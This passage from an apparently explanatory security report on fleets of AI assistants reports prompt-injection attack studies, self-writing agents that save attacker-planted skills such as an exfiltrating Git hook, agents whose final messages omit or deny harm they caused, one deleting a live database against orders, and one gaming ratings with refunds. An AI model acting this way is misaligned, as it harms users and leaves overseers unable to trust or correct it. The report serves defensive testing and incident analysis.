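Because the 1,000 assistants share a model, the more important question is whether an attack still works when the surrounding software changes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested this with attacks on a simulated email assistant. In a public challenge that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, each meant to make the assistant send a message without permission.

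The researchers later replayed attacks from the challenge on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that the participants hadn't been attacking, and 58% worked. They then tried the same attacks on a coding agent that also ran on GPT-4o, and 37% worked. The agent had a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), different tools and a different task, which was to analyse a data file that contained the emails.

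The attack's success rate fell from 58% to 37%, about two-thirds of the original, when almost everything except the model changed. Two connectors written for the same purpose would normally differ less than these two setups did. But the coding agent still had a tool for sending email, so the action the attacker wanted was still available. The prompt, the context and the tools also changed together, so nobody can tell which of them caused the drop.

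GPT-4o is also old. On the same attacks, GPT-5 mini did only a little better, at 47%, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning got down to 22.8%. In a more recent test, the researchers had a model write 500 new attacks based on patterns in the old ones. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2%). Nobody refined these attacks after seeing them fail, so a determined attacker would do better. None of these experiments included Opus 5.5, the model NanoClaw adopted in September.

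Abdelnabi and colleagues' records also show how much an assistant's security can depend on parts other than the model. In the first phase, about 24,400 submissions made the model send the exact message the attacker wanted. Detection software flagged about 21,400 of these, so only about 3,000 counted as successes, but all 24,400 would have succeeded against an assistant with the same model and no detector.

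Building a connector involves many smaller choices, and these can matter too. GPT-4o-mini resisted attacks best when the assistant fetched only two emails and the attacker's came second. It did worse when the assistant fetched ten and the attacker's was in the middle. In Korgul and colleagues' copy of Gmail, swapping one kind of clickable element for another raised the attack success rate from 6% to 46% on two models and from 9% to 66% on a third.

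Other choices make little difference. Korgul and colleagues also gave the agents each page as a screenshot, as its underlying code or as a simplified outline, and found that attacks succeeded about equally often with all three. A difference in a connector's code is therefore weak evidence of a difference in safety until somebody has tested that difference.

### What a red team can conclude about the other 999

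An attack succeeds only if the connector delivers the text, the model follows it, and the assistant has the permissions to do what the text instructs. A red team that succeeds against assistant 1 has shown that the model, the part all 1,000 assistants share, can fail in this way. Any other assistant with the same permissions is probably vulnerable if its connector delivers the same text. The red team should warn the owners of those assistants without waiting to test each one.

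If the attack worked because of a mistake in assistant 1's connector, such as treating a stranger's message as the owner's, the red team can be confident that the warning applies to assistants with the same connector code. It may not apply to the others, which the red team can check by sending them the same email.

A failed attack supports a much weaker conclusion, because any one stage could have stopped it. Suppose assistant 1's connector stopped the red team's 500 emails. If the model would have followed 2% of them, the rate for GPT-5.2 in the test above, an assistant with the same model and a connector that delivers every email would follow about ten.

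Even for assistant 1, 500 failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In the email challenge, the most effective single detector was a language model that judged each message. Teams that eventually got past it needed 506 submissions on average before their first success. A red team that gives up after 500 attempts has made about as many as one of those teams, and has tested only one copy.

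### Changing one component at a time

A better test would show which component was responsible. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) provides a small precedent. It describes four studies that use the same 20 scenarios and the same basic agent, each changing one thing. The first changed only the depth at which the planted instruction appeared to GPT-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time at the shallowest of five depths and never at the two deepest. Because everything else was fixed, depth must have caused the difference.

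For the email fleet, the red team would draw a random sample of, say, 60 deployments and record each one's model version, connector hash, permissions and standing instructions. It would copy these components into a test environment with an invented mailbox, choose one combination as a baseline, and send every version the same set of attack emails while changing a single component:

| What the red team changes | What it finds out | Which untested assistants the finding covers |
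|---|---|---|
| Removes the connector and gives the text directly to the model | How often the model follows planted instructions that reach it | Those with the same model version, if their instructions are similar |
| The connector | Which connectors block, weaken or help an attack | Those with the same connector code; for the rest, only an estimate of how common the problem is |
| The model version | Whether an upgrade makes attacks easier or harder | Those that have had the same upgrade |
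| The permissions | Whether an attack that fools the model can do any harm | Those with the same permissions, enforced in the same way |
| The owner's instructions and the assistant's memory | Whether personal settings weaken the model's resistance | Few, since these vary most |

The first row is close to what many existing tests measure. In the competition, the attacker's text went into a conversation that the organisers had already prepared. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan took 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed each from the point where the attack would appear. Tests like these provide information about the model, but they bypass any connector that would have removed the text. The report warns that replaying a session recorded with one model can make another behave oddly, and that Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude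 models, so comparisons between models need care.

Changing one component at a time takes far fewer runs than testing every combination. With 60 connectors, three model versions and four sets of permissions, there are 720 combinations. If the red team sends 50 emails to each and repeats every email three times, that makes 108,000 runs. Starting from a baseline and changing one component at a time takes 65 combinations and 9,750 runs. The repeats are necessary because attacks are unreliable. An attack that works half the time will fail all three times in one case out of eight.

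The red team should start from a baseline assistant with the other protections turned off, so that a weakness in the component under test can show up. If the baseline assistant has permission only to read mail, for example, no email can make it send anything, and all 60 connectors will look equally safe. After testing the baseline, the team can turn the protections back on one by one to measure what each contributes.

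Testing components separately can miss problems that arise only when they are combined. This limitation is serious because Bai and colleagues found that the safest model on one harness wasn't the safest on another. The red team should therefore also attack some of the sampled assistants exactly as their owners run them. If the results are much worse than the separate tests suggest, two components are interacting, and the red team should test that pair together.

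The attack emails also need to vary. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the planted instruction and whether the attacker wants to change the agent's memory. They found that nine existing test sets, even combined, left out 13% of the possible pairs of categories. When they altered 40 existing test cases to have chosen properties, some attacks succeeded where the originals had failed. The red team also cannot adapt its attacks if it uses only a fixed set of emails, so it should spend part of its time trying to break a few individual connectors by any means it can find.

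The report to the owners should give separate results for each component. For example, it might state that 6 of 50 emails made a certain model version try to forward mail, that 40 of the 60 sampled connectors delivered those emails intact, and that 25 of those 40 belonged to assistants with permission to send to any address. It should list the versions and hashes behind each number, so that an owner whose assistant wasn't in the sample could check which findings apply to it. The owner of an untested connector would learn how the model behaves and how common the weakness is, but would still need someone to send those six emails to their own assistant.

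## Configuration drift in OpenClaw and in agents that write their own skills

The hashes in a red team's report identify the assistants as they were on the day of the test. Afterwards, owners install updates, edit instructions and add tools, and the assistants save notes and scripts. Engineers call a running system's gradual departure from its recorded or approved state "configuration drift". Assistant 1 may therefore no longer be the program that the red team attacked, and two assistants that were identical in January may differ by June.

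### The same changes in a different order

System administrators who look after hundreds of similar computers have dealt with drift for decades. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) describes how these machines can diverge when people change them one at a time and nobody compares the results. Administrators usually respond with convergence, which means listing some things that should be true of every machine, such as the contents of certain files, and having a program repair whatever differs. Anything missing from the list can keep drifting. Congruence, a stricter approach, keeps every machine in complete agreement with a full description of what should be on its disk, for example by rebuilding the machine from a known starting point and applying the same recorded changes in the same order.

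The order of configuration changes matters even when each change is sensible. Suppose two assistants start with the same permissions file, which contains only the line "mail: allow". Their owners make the same two changes in opposite orders. One change replaces every "allow" in the file with "ask", so that the assistant needs the owner's permission before acting. The other installs a calendar skill, which adds the line "calendar: allow". The assistant that gets the skill last can use the calendar without asking, while the other assistant must ask first.

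| Order of the changes | Resulting file |
|---|---|
| Replace "allow" with "ask", then install the calendar skill | mail: ask; calendar: allow |
| Install the calendar skill, then replace "allow" with "ask" | mail: ask; calendar: ask |

Both owners made the same changes, but only the first owner's assistant can delete appointments without asking. A convergence program that checked only the mail setting would find nothing wrong with either assistant. Rebuilding both assistants from one full description would give them the same file.

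Ten changes can be made in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. Most of those orders probably lead to the same result, but testing one doesn't show which others do. Traugott and Brown therefore concluded that changes must reach production machines in the order they were tested. They also thought a fixed order was the cheapest way to manage many machines, since every other method they knew of seemed to need more testing or carry more risk.

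They point out that a machine that maintains itself runs self-modifying code, because the tools that make the changes sit on the disk they are changing. The same is true of an assistant that a coding agent keeps rewriting. For the 1,000 email assistants, congruence would require a separate description of each owner's version. Rebuilding assistant 412 from its description would restore the state somebody approved, even though no other assistant shares it. NanoClaw's migration tool does something similar, except that a model may write some of the owner's changes differently each time.

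### What public OpenClaw configurations show

Measuring drift in OpenClaw would require records of the same installations at several dates. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-spreading attacks, provides data from a single date. On 27 April 2026, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for public copies of openclaw.json, the file that holds an installation's settings, and found 104 files in 88 repositories. Of these, 49 were templates, 36 were backups of configurations that users had run, 14 belonged to active deployments, and five were in the wrong format. Removing duplicates and unreadable files left 82 to analyse.

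They looked for three protections. Execution control limits the commands the agent can run, sandboxing confines its tools to a container, and gateway authentication makes anyone who connects to the agent prove who they are.

| Files | Number | Execution control | Sandboxing | Gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All files analysed, including templates | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

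No backup or active deployment restricted commands or used the sandbox, so the three files with execution control must have been templates. Many owners had evidently thought about security, since 29 of the 36 backups required authentication. Authentication keeps strangers from connecting to the agent, but it doesn't protect against a malicious email that the agent fetches for its owner.

The same survey covers 393 community templates for SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's personality and values. Of these, 216 had no security instructions. Most of the others had general rules, such as never recording passwords in logs. Almost none included instructions to protect the agent's configuration files from changes requested by other agents.

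Zhang, Wei and colleagues also found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system, which help explain why owners leave it off. One owner had spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to an older version. Another report describes a fault in which choosing "Always Allow" for whoami, a harmless command that prints the user's name, added the whole command shell to OpenClaw's list of approved programs. The agent could then run almost anything, and the owner had no obvious reason to suspect it.

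Public files aren't a random sample of OpenClaw installations. Careful owners may keep their settings private, which would make public files look worse than the rest. But people who store their settings on GitHub are probably more technical than the average owner and may know more about security. The backups and the active deployments also differ greatly, with authentication in 81% of one group and 14% of the other, so it's unclear which group, if either, resembles the unpublished installations.

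Even if the files were a random sample, finding no sandbox among 14 active deployments would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 23% of all deployments having one. For the 36 backups, the limit is just under 10%. The survey would also miss protections outside the settings file, such as running OpenClaw on a separate computer with nothing valuable on it. The files date from April, so they don't reflect any later change in OpenClaw's defaults.

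Based on the survey, it is safer for an assessor to assume that an OpenClaw agent in a fleet has no sandbox if nobody has checked its settings. An owner who says it has one should be able to show the setting.

### When a model's name stays the same

An agent's behaviour can change while its configuration file stays the same. Many files name the model by an alias, a short label such as "opus" that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Pinning the model means naming the exact version instead.

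Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, gave each agent a forum post and a comment disputing it, and recorded whether the agent replied or declined to. On posts from a forum about building computers, Claude Code under its default alias declined 32% of the time. When the researchers pinned Opus 4.7, or called that model directly without Claude Code, the rate was 7–11%.

The alias led to a different model, Opus 4.6, but the researchers estimated that the change of version accounted for only about 2.5 of the 25 percentage points between the default and pinned rates. They attributed about 12.5 points to Claude Code's scaffolding, such as its tool wrappers and message templates, and about 10 to its standard system prompt.

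These estimates are very uncertain. The 32% comes from only 40 cases, with a margin of error of 15 points either way, and the researchers say the three contributions can't be separated statistically. The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with their finding that Opus 4.7 declined about equally often with and without Claude Code. The gap between the alias and the pinned version disappeared on Moltbook, another discussion site.

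Other comparisons in the same paper use much larger samples. Across nine forums, GPT-5.5 declined 27.9 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 when both ran without agent software. The difference was 50.3 points on a forum for idle thoughts but only 3.3 on one about building computers. Someone who tested only on the computer-building forum would have concluded that little had changed.

The harness's effect is clearest in a test where the researchers either showed Opus 4.7 the text of the challenge or told it only that somebody had replied. Called directly, the model declined 40.5% of the time when it could see the challenge and 35.4% when it couldn't. Inside Claude Code, the rates were 51.3% and 20.0%, which widened the gap from about five points to 31.

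Declining to answer a forum comment isn't a safety failure, and an email assistant's resistance to planted instructions might change more or less than this behavior did. But the study shows why "we use Opus" is a poor description of what somebody tested. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan recommend explicitly fixing the model version, what the alias refers to, the scaffolding and the system prompt. They also want the audit record to include how the researchers accessed the model and which program interpreted its answers.

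A pinned assistant doesn't get a newer model's better resistance to attacks until somebody changes the setting. But because the change happens on a known date, the assistant can be tested before and after it.

### Tools that an agent makes for itself

An agent can also drift without any action by its owner or the model's provider. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if it changes itself to perform better, keeps the changes between sessions, and makes them without asking for approval each time. An assistant that writes and reuses its own tools meets this definition, but one that only stores every conversation doesn't. If a malicious message misleads an ordinary agent, starting a new session removes the effect, but a self-evolving agent may have saved the effect in its memory or in a tool.

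A saved tool can cause trouble even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, with each pair built around a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive, a single file that contains several others, into a given folder. This task was harmless, and the agent could save a tool for doing it. The second task was to unpack another archive, which might contain a file with a deceptive path that would make a tool write outside the folder if it didn't check paths. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

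Agents based on eight models were unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool had a flaw. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. So a reviewer who caught every flawed tool when the agent created it would still have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases.

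In a more realistic case, a sound tool became unsafe when an agent reused it on different data. The agent had written the tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list that included names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

With only 25 pairs, one case moves a model's score by four percentage points. All eight models are also now old. The scores don't measure how much harm came from reusing tools, since a model that writes a careless tool for the first archive might write equally careless code for the second if it started from scratch. But saving the tool means that a single mistake can affect every later task that uses it.

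Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool for flaws before the agent saves it, then having a language model check that it is suitable each time the agent reuses it. They didn't test this, but they did test a simpler measure for external tools, using 371 samples made by hiding malicious code in popular GitHub projects. Telling agents to assess each project's safety and reject unsafe ones raised the refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0% with one model and from 2.7% to 68.5% with another, so both agents still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples.

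This kind of drift can be sudden. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent learned from 100 rounds of conversations, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed, so an assessor who tested it at round 50 would have seen no warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

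### Saved skills that repeat an attack

An agent that writes its own skills can save an attack as a skill and repeat it long after the attacker has gone. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example involving a Git hook, a script that runs automatically on certain Git actions. A user asks Claude Code for a hook that sends the project's private settings to an outside address, and asks it to save this as the standard method. Many tasks later, somebody requests only the standard hooks for a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a hook that sends the private settings out again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

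To find out how often this happens, the researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks each:

1. The agent does three malicious tasks, then three harmless tasks of a related kind, and repeats this pattern twice more.
2. After every three tasks, a skill-writing method updates the agent's collection of skills.
3. Each task starts in a fresh container with no earlier conversation or files, so only the skills carry over.
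4. The agent finishes with three harmless tasks in a new session, and the researchers check whether it does any harm.

The study tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all running the same model, with several methods for creating skills. In all 21 combinations, the agent saved unsafe skills. In 19, it retrieved at least one of them during the final tasks, and in 15 it caused harm in those tasks (14 according to a second, independent judge).

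The amount of harm depended on the combination of method and agent. With the EvoSkill method, every agent did harm in 25–31% of the final tasks. With SkillOpt, none of the four agents did. SkillOpt produced very unsafe skills on OpenClaw, but the agent never retrieved them. Someone who inspected only the saved files would have ranked that combination among the most dangerous.

These rates come from a severe test, because an attacker wrote nine of the 18 tasks from which the agent learned. When the researchers replaced those nine with harmless ones, average harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. An assistant that receives few malicious requests should therefore cause much less harm. But a few may be enough for an attacker, because in a follow-up with two of the combinations, the first three malicious tasks accounted for most of the increase in harm.

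Owners also have a good reason to leave skill-writing on, because it helped agents complete more of the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations. But it also made agents carry out more of the malicious tasks in 17 of the 21.

Mao and colleagues then tested ways of preventing the problem on OpenClaw. In their own system, SafeEvolve, one model checks each new skill for unsafe passages, and another can delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. Later, the system favours skills that have been useful and low in risk, and retires those linked to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. They also tested a version that considered only usefulness, along with two existing products. SecureClaw applies fixed security rules to an OpenClaw installation, while ClawKeeper combines safety skills, plugins and a separate monitoring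 program.

| Protection | Final tasks with harm | Final tasks in which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 35.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 24.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 8.7% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 11.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but its agent completed far fewer tasks. The best systems differed by only one or two harmful tasks. Each row covers 150 final tasks, 75 for each of two skill-writing methods, so 4.0% is six tasks, 4.7% is seven and 5.3% is eight. On these figures, SecureClaw was about as safe as SafeEvolve, and its agent completed one and a half times as many tasks. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agent retrieved unsafe skills much less often, which could matter in situations the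 final tasks didn't cover.

### Comparing an assistant with its approved state

To detect drift, an owner needs a baseline, a record of the approved configuration that nobody can alter without being noticed. The simplest check is to hash every file and compare the results with the baseline. When the files belong to an agent, this check produces too many alarms, because the agent's logs, counters and memory change all day.

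*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a system called Know Your Agents that hashes only the fields that determine what an agent is supposed to do. Quadri counts 18 such fields, including the system prompt, the model, the available and forbidden tools, the level of access and the degree of human oversight. The system writes these fields in a standard form so that equivalent configurations always give the same hash. If the current hash differs from the approved one, the system retrieves the approved version, lists the fields that changed and alerts a person.

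KYA also compares the configured level of human oversight with the actual level. If the settings require a person to take part in decisions but the agent acts alone 90% of the time, KYA flags the mismatch, even though no setting has changed.

The evidence for KYA's drift detection is thin. Drift detection was one part of a nine-part functional test, which the software passed on four types of database. Passing shows that the feature runs correctly, but not how much real drift it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The paper also comes from the company that makes the software.

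Detecting a change in one component doesn't show which other components the change affects. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) adapts long-standing software engineering methods for tracking versions. ACM gives every prompt, model, tool, skill and agent its own record, which nobody can edit once it is saved, so any change creates a new version. The records also list each component's dependencies. If a developer replaces a model, ACM can mark every agent that uses it as affected, then everything that relies on those agents.

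This process always ends because each component has one of a limited number of impact levels, and the level can rise but never fall. Quessadda-Vial also proves that there is a single lowest set of levels consistent with the original change, so ACM gives the same answer each time. Quessadda-Vial tested ACM on configurations from three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found that it kept the information needed to trace dependencies and assess changes. The result is limited to those configurations. In the email fleet, a system like this could find every assistant whose connector uses a faulty outside library, provided somebody had recorded the library.

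### Tracking what the agent is allowed to do

An assistant can become more dangerous without any change to its code. Suppose a connector logs in to a mailbox with a read-only credential, and the owner replaces that credential with one that also allows sending and deleting. The connector's code and hash stay the same, but a planted instruction could now do much more harm.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calls this authority drift. It proposes extending the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, to include an agent's permissions, credentials, memory, independence from human control, approval rules and logging. A normal bill of materials might show that an agent includes a web browser library, but not that it can send email without approval. With the extended record, a program can compare two versions and report, for example, that the new one no longer requires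 approval before sending email.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 random changes to them, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or turning off logging. The program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. This is reassuring about the program but is little evidence that it would detect drift in practice, because the researchers made the changes in the records themselves. If an owner widens a credential without updating the record, the program can't detect the change. Dutta and Moharir state that the method depends on accurate declarations and doesn't certify an agent as safe.

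For the 1,000 email assistants, it would be better to fill in as much of the record as possible automatically. The email provider's records show what each credential permits, and the container software's settings show which folders and network addresses the assistant can reach. These sources are more trustworthy than the owner's memory or the assistant's own account.

With a baseline, a red team can also estimate how quickly its test results go out of date. Suppose a random 5% of the assistants change in some relevant way each week. After ten weeks, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still be as they were when the team drew its sample. The team could keep the results for sampled assistants whose records hadn't changed, but it would need new tests to make a claim about the current fleet.

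### Changes that a hash can't reveal

Some important changes happen in things that an owner cannot hash. Quadri acknowledges that KYA will miss a change in the provider's model, in the data that a tool returns, or in the collection of documents that an agent searches. Other important changes happen in parts of the configuration that normally change.

| Change to assistant 412 | Why the hash may not help | What could reveal it |
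|---|---|---|
| The provider points the alias "opus" to a new model | The model field still contains the same word | A log of the exact version that answered each request, and repeated tests |
| The email service starts converting formatted messages to plain text | The connector is the same, but hidden text that it used to strip now looks like ordinary text | Test emails sent through the real service |
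| Somebody adds an attacker's address to the approved recipients | The owner often edits the list, so a new hash looks routine | A review of each new address |
| The assistant saves an unsafe skill | The baseline doesn't cover skills, or covers them and changes every day | A check when the assistant saves the skill and again when it uses it |

For the last two rows, the owner has to choose whether the hash covers the list of recipients. If it does, every legitimate addition triggers an alarm, and the owner may learn to approve changes without looking. If it doesn't, it won't detect an address added by an attacker. A hash shows only that something changed, so a corrected spelling and a dangerous new instruction trigger the same kind of alarm.

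Regular behavioural tests can detect some changes that the hash misses. Suppose an assistant follows 2% of planted instructions, and a silent model update raises this to 10%. The owner sends 50 test emails a week, each containing a planted instruction, and investigates if the assistant follows four or more. If the outcomes are independent, the test has about a 75% chance of catching the change in any given week. Without a change, it would raise a false alarm in about 1.8% of weeks. That is tolerable for one owner, but across 1,000 assistants it means about 18 false alarms a week.

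A fleet's developers can avoid most of that work when the change is in a shared component. When a provider replaces the model behind an alias, every assistant that uses the alias is affected, so the developers can run thousands of test emails on a handful of assistants and warn everyone else. The same goes for a change in the email service, although connectors may react to it differently. But a skill that assistant 412 wrote for itself exists only on that assistant. Testing the other 999 won't find it, so somebody has to check assistant 412's skills directly.

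## Incident analysis when every copy differs

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer found that Linkable, a site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages, would show anyone a list of its users. He could read roughly 500 email addresses by changing one of the site's requests. Linkable was built with Lovable, a service that writes websites from plain-language descriptions. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

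*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of other Lovable sites the next day. A script visited the homepages of 1,645 sites in Lovable's public showcase, recorded each page's requests to outside services, and changed each request to ask for all the data. This worked on 170 sites (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services.

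Although these were generated web applications rather than agents, they show how one omission can recur in separately generated code. A Lovable site's code runs mostly in the visitor's browser and sends requests straight to a database with a key that anyone can read. This is safe only if the database has row-level security, rules for which rows each visitor may read or change. On the 170 sites, these rules were missing or too loose. Each site lacked a few correct lines, but a line-by-line comparison of their code would probably have revealed little in common because the sites had different owners, purposes and data.

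The true share of faulty sites may have been higher, because the script checked only homepages and never logged in. The showcase also wasn't a random sample, and its sites were presumably better than most.

Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but didn't reply further. On 24 April it released a security scan. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a site had any row-level rule, not whether the rule was right. A month later, Linkable seemed to have rules for logged-in visitors, but a request without login details bypassed them, and Palmer could add a record marked as paid.

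*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Lovable's public response: "We're not yet where we want to be in terms of security". In April the company had told users that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a human security review for sensitive data.

The flaw then received an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) assigns the flaw to Lovable "through 2025-04-15", not to the individual sites. It marks the entry as disputed because Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. Assigning the flaw to the generator partly solves the problem DiRienzo raised about NanoClaw, since people can refer to the flaw even though the generated code has no version number. But a site's owner can't tell from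 the entry whether their site is affected.

### The records an investigator needs

In Ezell and colleagues' framework, the causes of an incident form a chain, in which system and contextual factors come first and make a cognitive error more likely. The agent may make this error when observing something, interpreting it, making a decision or acting. For example, an assistant might misread an address because its connector cut off the end of a message.

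To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a separate log of inputs and outputs for the model and for each part of the harness. They also want every incident report to include the exact version of the system, partly so that investigators can group incidents that involve the same one. For a product like Copilot, a version number is enough. Connector 412 has no version number that anyone else's connector shares, so other records have to do this job:

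| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The generated source code, with the exact versions of its outside packages | What this connector does |
| The generator's model version and instructions, and the owner's request | Which other connectors might contain the same mistake |
| The permissions of each credential at the time | How much harm the assistant could do, and which other owners face the same risk |
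| The inputs and outputs of each component | Where the mistake first appeared |
| A dated history of changes | Whether today's code is the code that failed |

The provenance records described earlier would supply much of this. The source code is the most urgent item to preserve. An investigator can download another copy of a standard program if its owner deletes it after a failure, but if a coding agent rewrites connector 412 the day after an incident and nobody saved the old code, no copy of the program that failed exists.

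Activity logs are a poor substitute for source code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an example in which GPT-Researcher, an agent that researches a question and writes a report, produced a report with false information. From the log, an investigator could rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, leaving a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But the log didn't record which function call had loaded the document. The source code contained 1,895 calls through which outside data could enter, and clues from the log eliminated only 377 of them. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

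Cai and colleagues built a tool that groups code by the kind of information source it handles, such as a web page or a stored document. The tool found the right call in all eight attacks they studied, across five applications. They designed it for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, and left out agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next.

They also explain why developers often don't log individual function calls. Some don't foresee which calls will matter, and others turn off detailed logging to save time or protect privacy. For generated connectors, the skill can include instructions for the coding agent to build in certain logging from the start. For an email connector, it could require a log entry for every recipient address the connector receives from the model and every address it sends to the provider.

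### Reconstructing what happened

After an incident, investigators have to reconstruct what happened, reproduce the failure and find out who else is exposed. These tasks need different evidence. Palmer, for example, found 170 exposed sites without reconstructing how Lovable's model had written any of them.

Gruber and Hilgert (*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026) studied what OpenClaw leaves behind on a computer that could help reconstruct an incident. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, and compared the disk's contents before and after each one. The best evidence was in the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages and each tool call with its arguments and result. Backup copies of the settings file also let an investigator estimate which settings were in force on a given date.

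Some important evidence was missing. OpenClaw didn't save the complete text the model received at each step. It sometimes kept a list of the available tools, but not the code behind them. It also deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours, so an investigator should copy those first. The principle is to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) extends it to AI systems in general.

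Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigator's access determines what they can conclude. The model's provider can examine its internals and training data. Whoever runs the agent usually has the logs, prompts and settings, but not the model itself. An outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs. The owner of assistant 412 has the second kind of access, and can find out what the assistant did but not what inside the model caused it. Even the model's inputs can be hard to piece together. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions come from several places, including the harness and the model provider.

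Asking the agent what happened is an unreliable way to investigate an incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 publicly reported incidents as simulations and ran current models on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them. GPT-5.6-luna's final message did the same in 18 of the 49 sessions in which it caused harm.

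An accurate transcript can also omit the harm. In one of these simulations, GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through a malicious tool server in all three trials, and the server secretly added another recipient. The address in the agent's tool call would look correct, so an investigator would have to check what the server sent.

### Reproducing the failure

A failure may not recur when someone repeats the same steps. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of regular tasks. Files such as settings and credentials were the same each time, but anything that depended on the model's choices could vary.

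Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, measured this variation on a financial research agent that comes with a public benchmark. They ran the same configuration seven times on 18 questions and graded the answers against 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 criteria per run, and 15 to 28 criteria switched between pass and fail from one run to the next. The total score can hide these changes. The first run met 119 criteria and the second met 116, but 19 individual results had changed, with 11 criteria lost and eight gained.

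A single replay that doesn't reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident wasn't real. If an assistant makes a certain mistake 2% of the time, an investigator who repeats the situation 20 times has only a one in three chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98²⁰). Reaching a 95% chance takes about 150 attempts. Replay also requires the provider to still offer the same model version, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that silent updates can make this impossible.

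Investigators can save a lot of effort by testing the model separately from the code. A connector is usually an ordinary program, so it will normally do the same thing again if it receives the logged tool call and the same contact list. One run may be enough to confirm or rule out a fault in the connector's code, while the model's choices need many repetitions.

Repeating a failure isn't enough to identify its cause, because the agent might have failed even without the suspected cause. Wang and colleagues therefore built two versions of every simulation, one with the suspected cause and one without it. One pair was based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the owner had told it to change nothing. According to the public account, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In the simulation, running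 the project's tests wiped the live records, while in the control version the tests used a temporary database. Agents destroyed the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of their 108 simulations, but that figure includes simulations in which only older or weaker models failed, and some that the researchers revised after a first attempt didn't work. In the first round, five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 (53%). Across all the simulations, these five models caused the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of control sessions. A successful simulation shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. Investigators can reproduce a generated connector's failure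 more closely if they have saved the code that failed.

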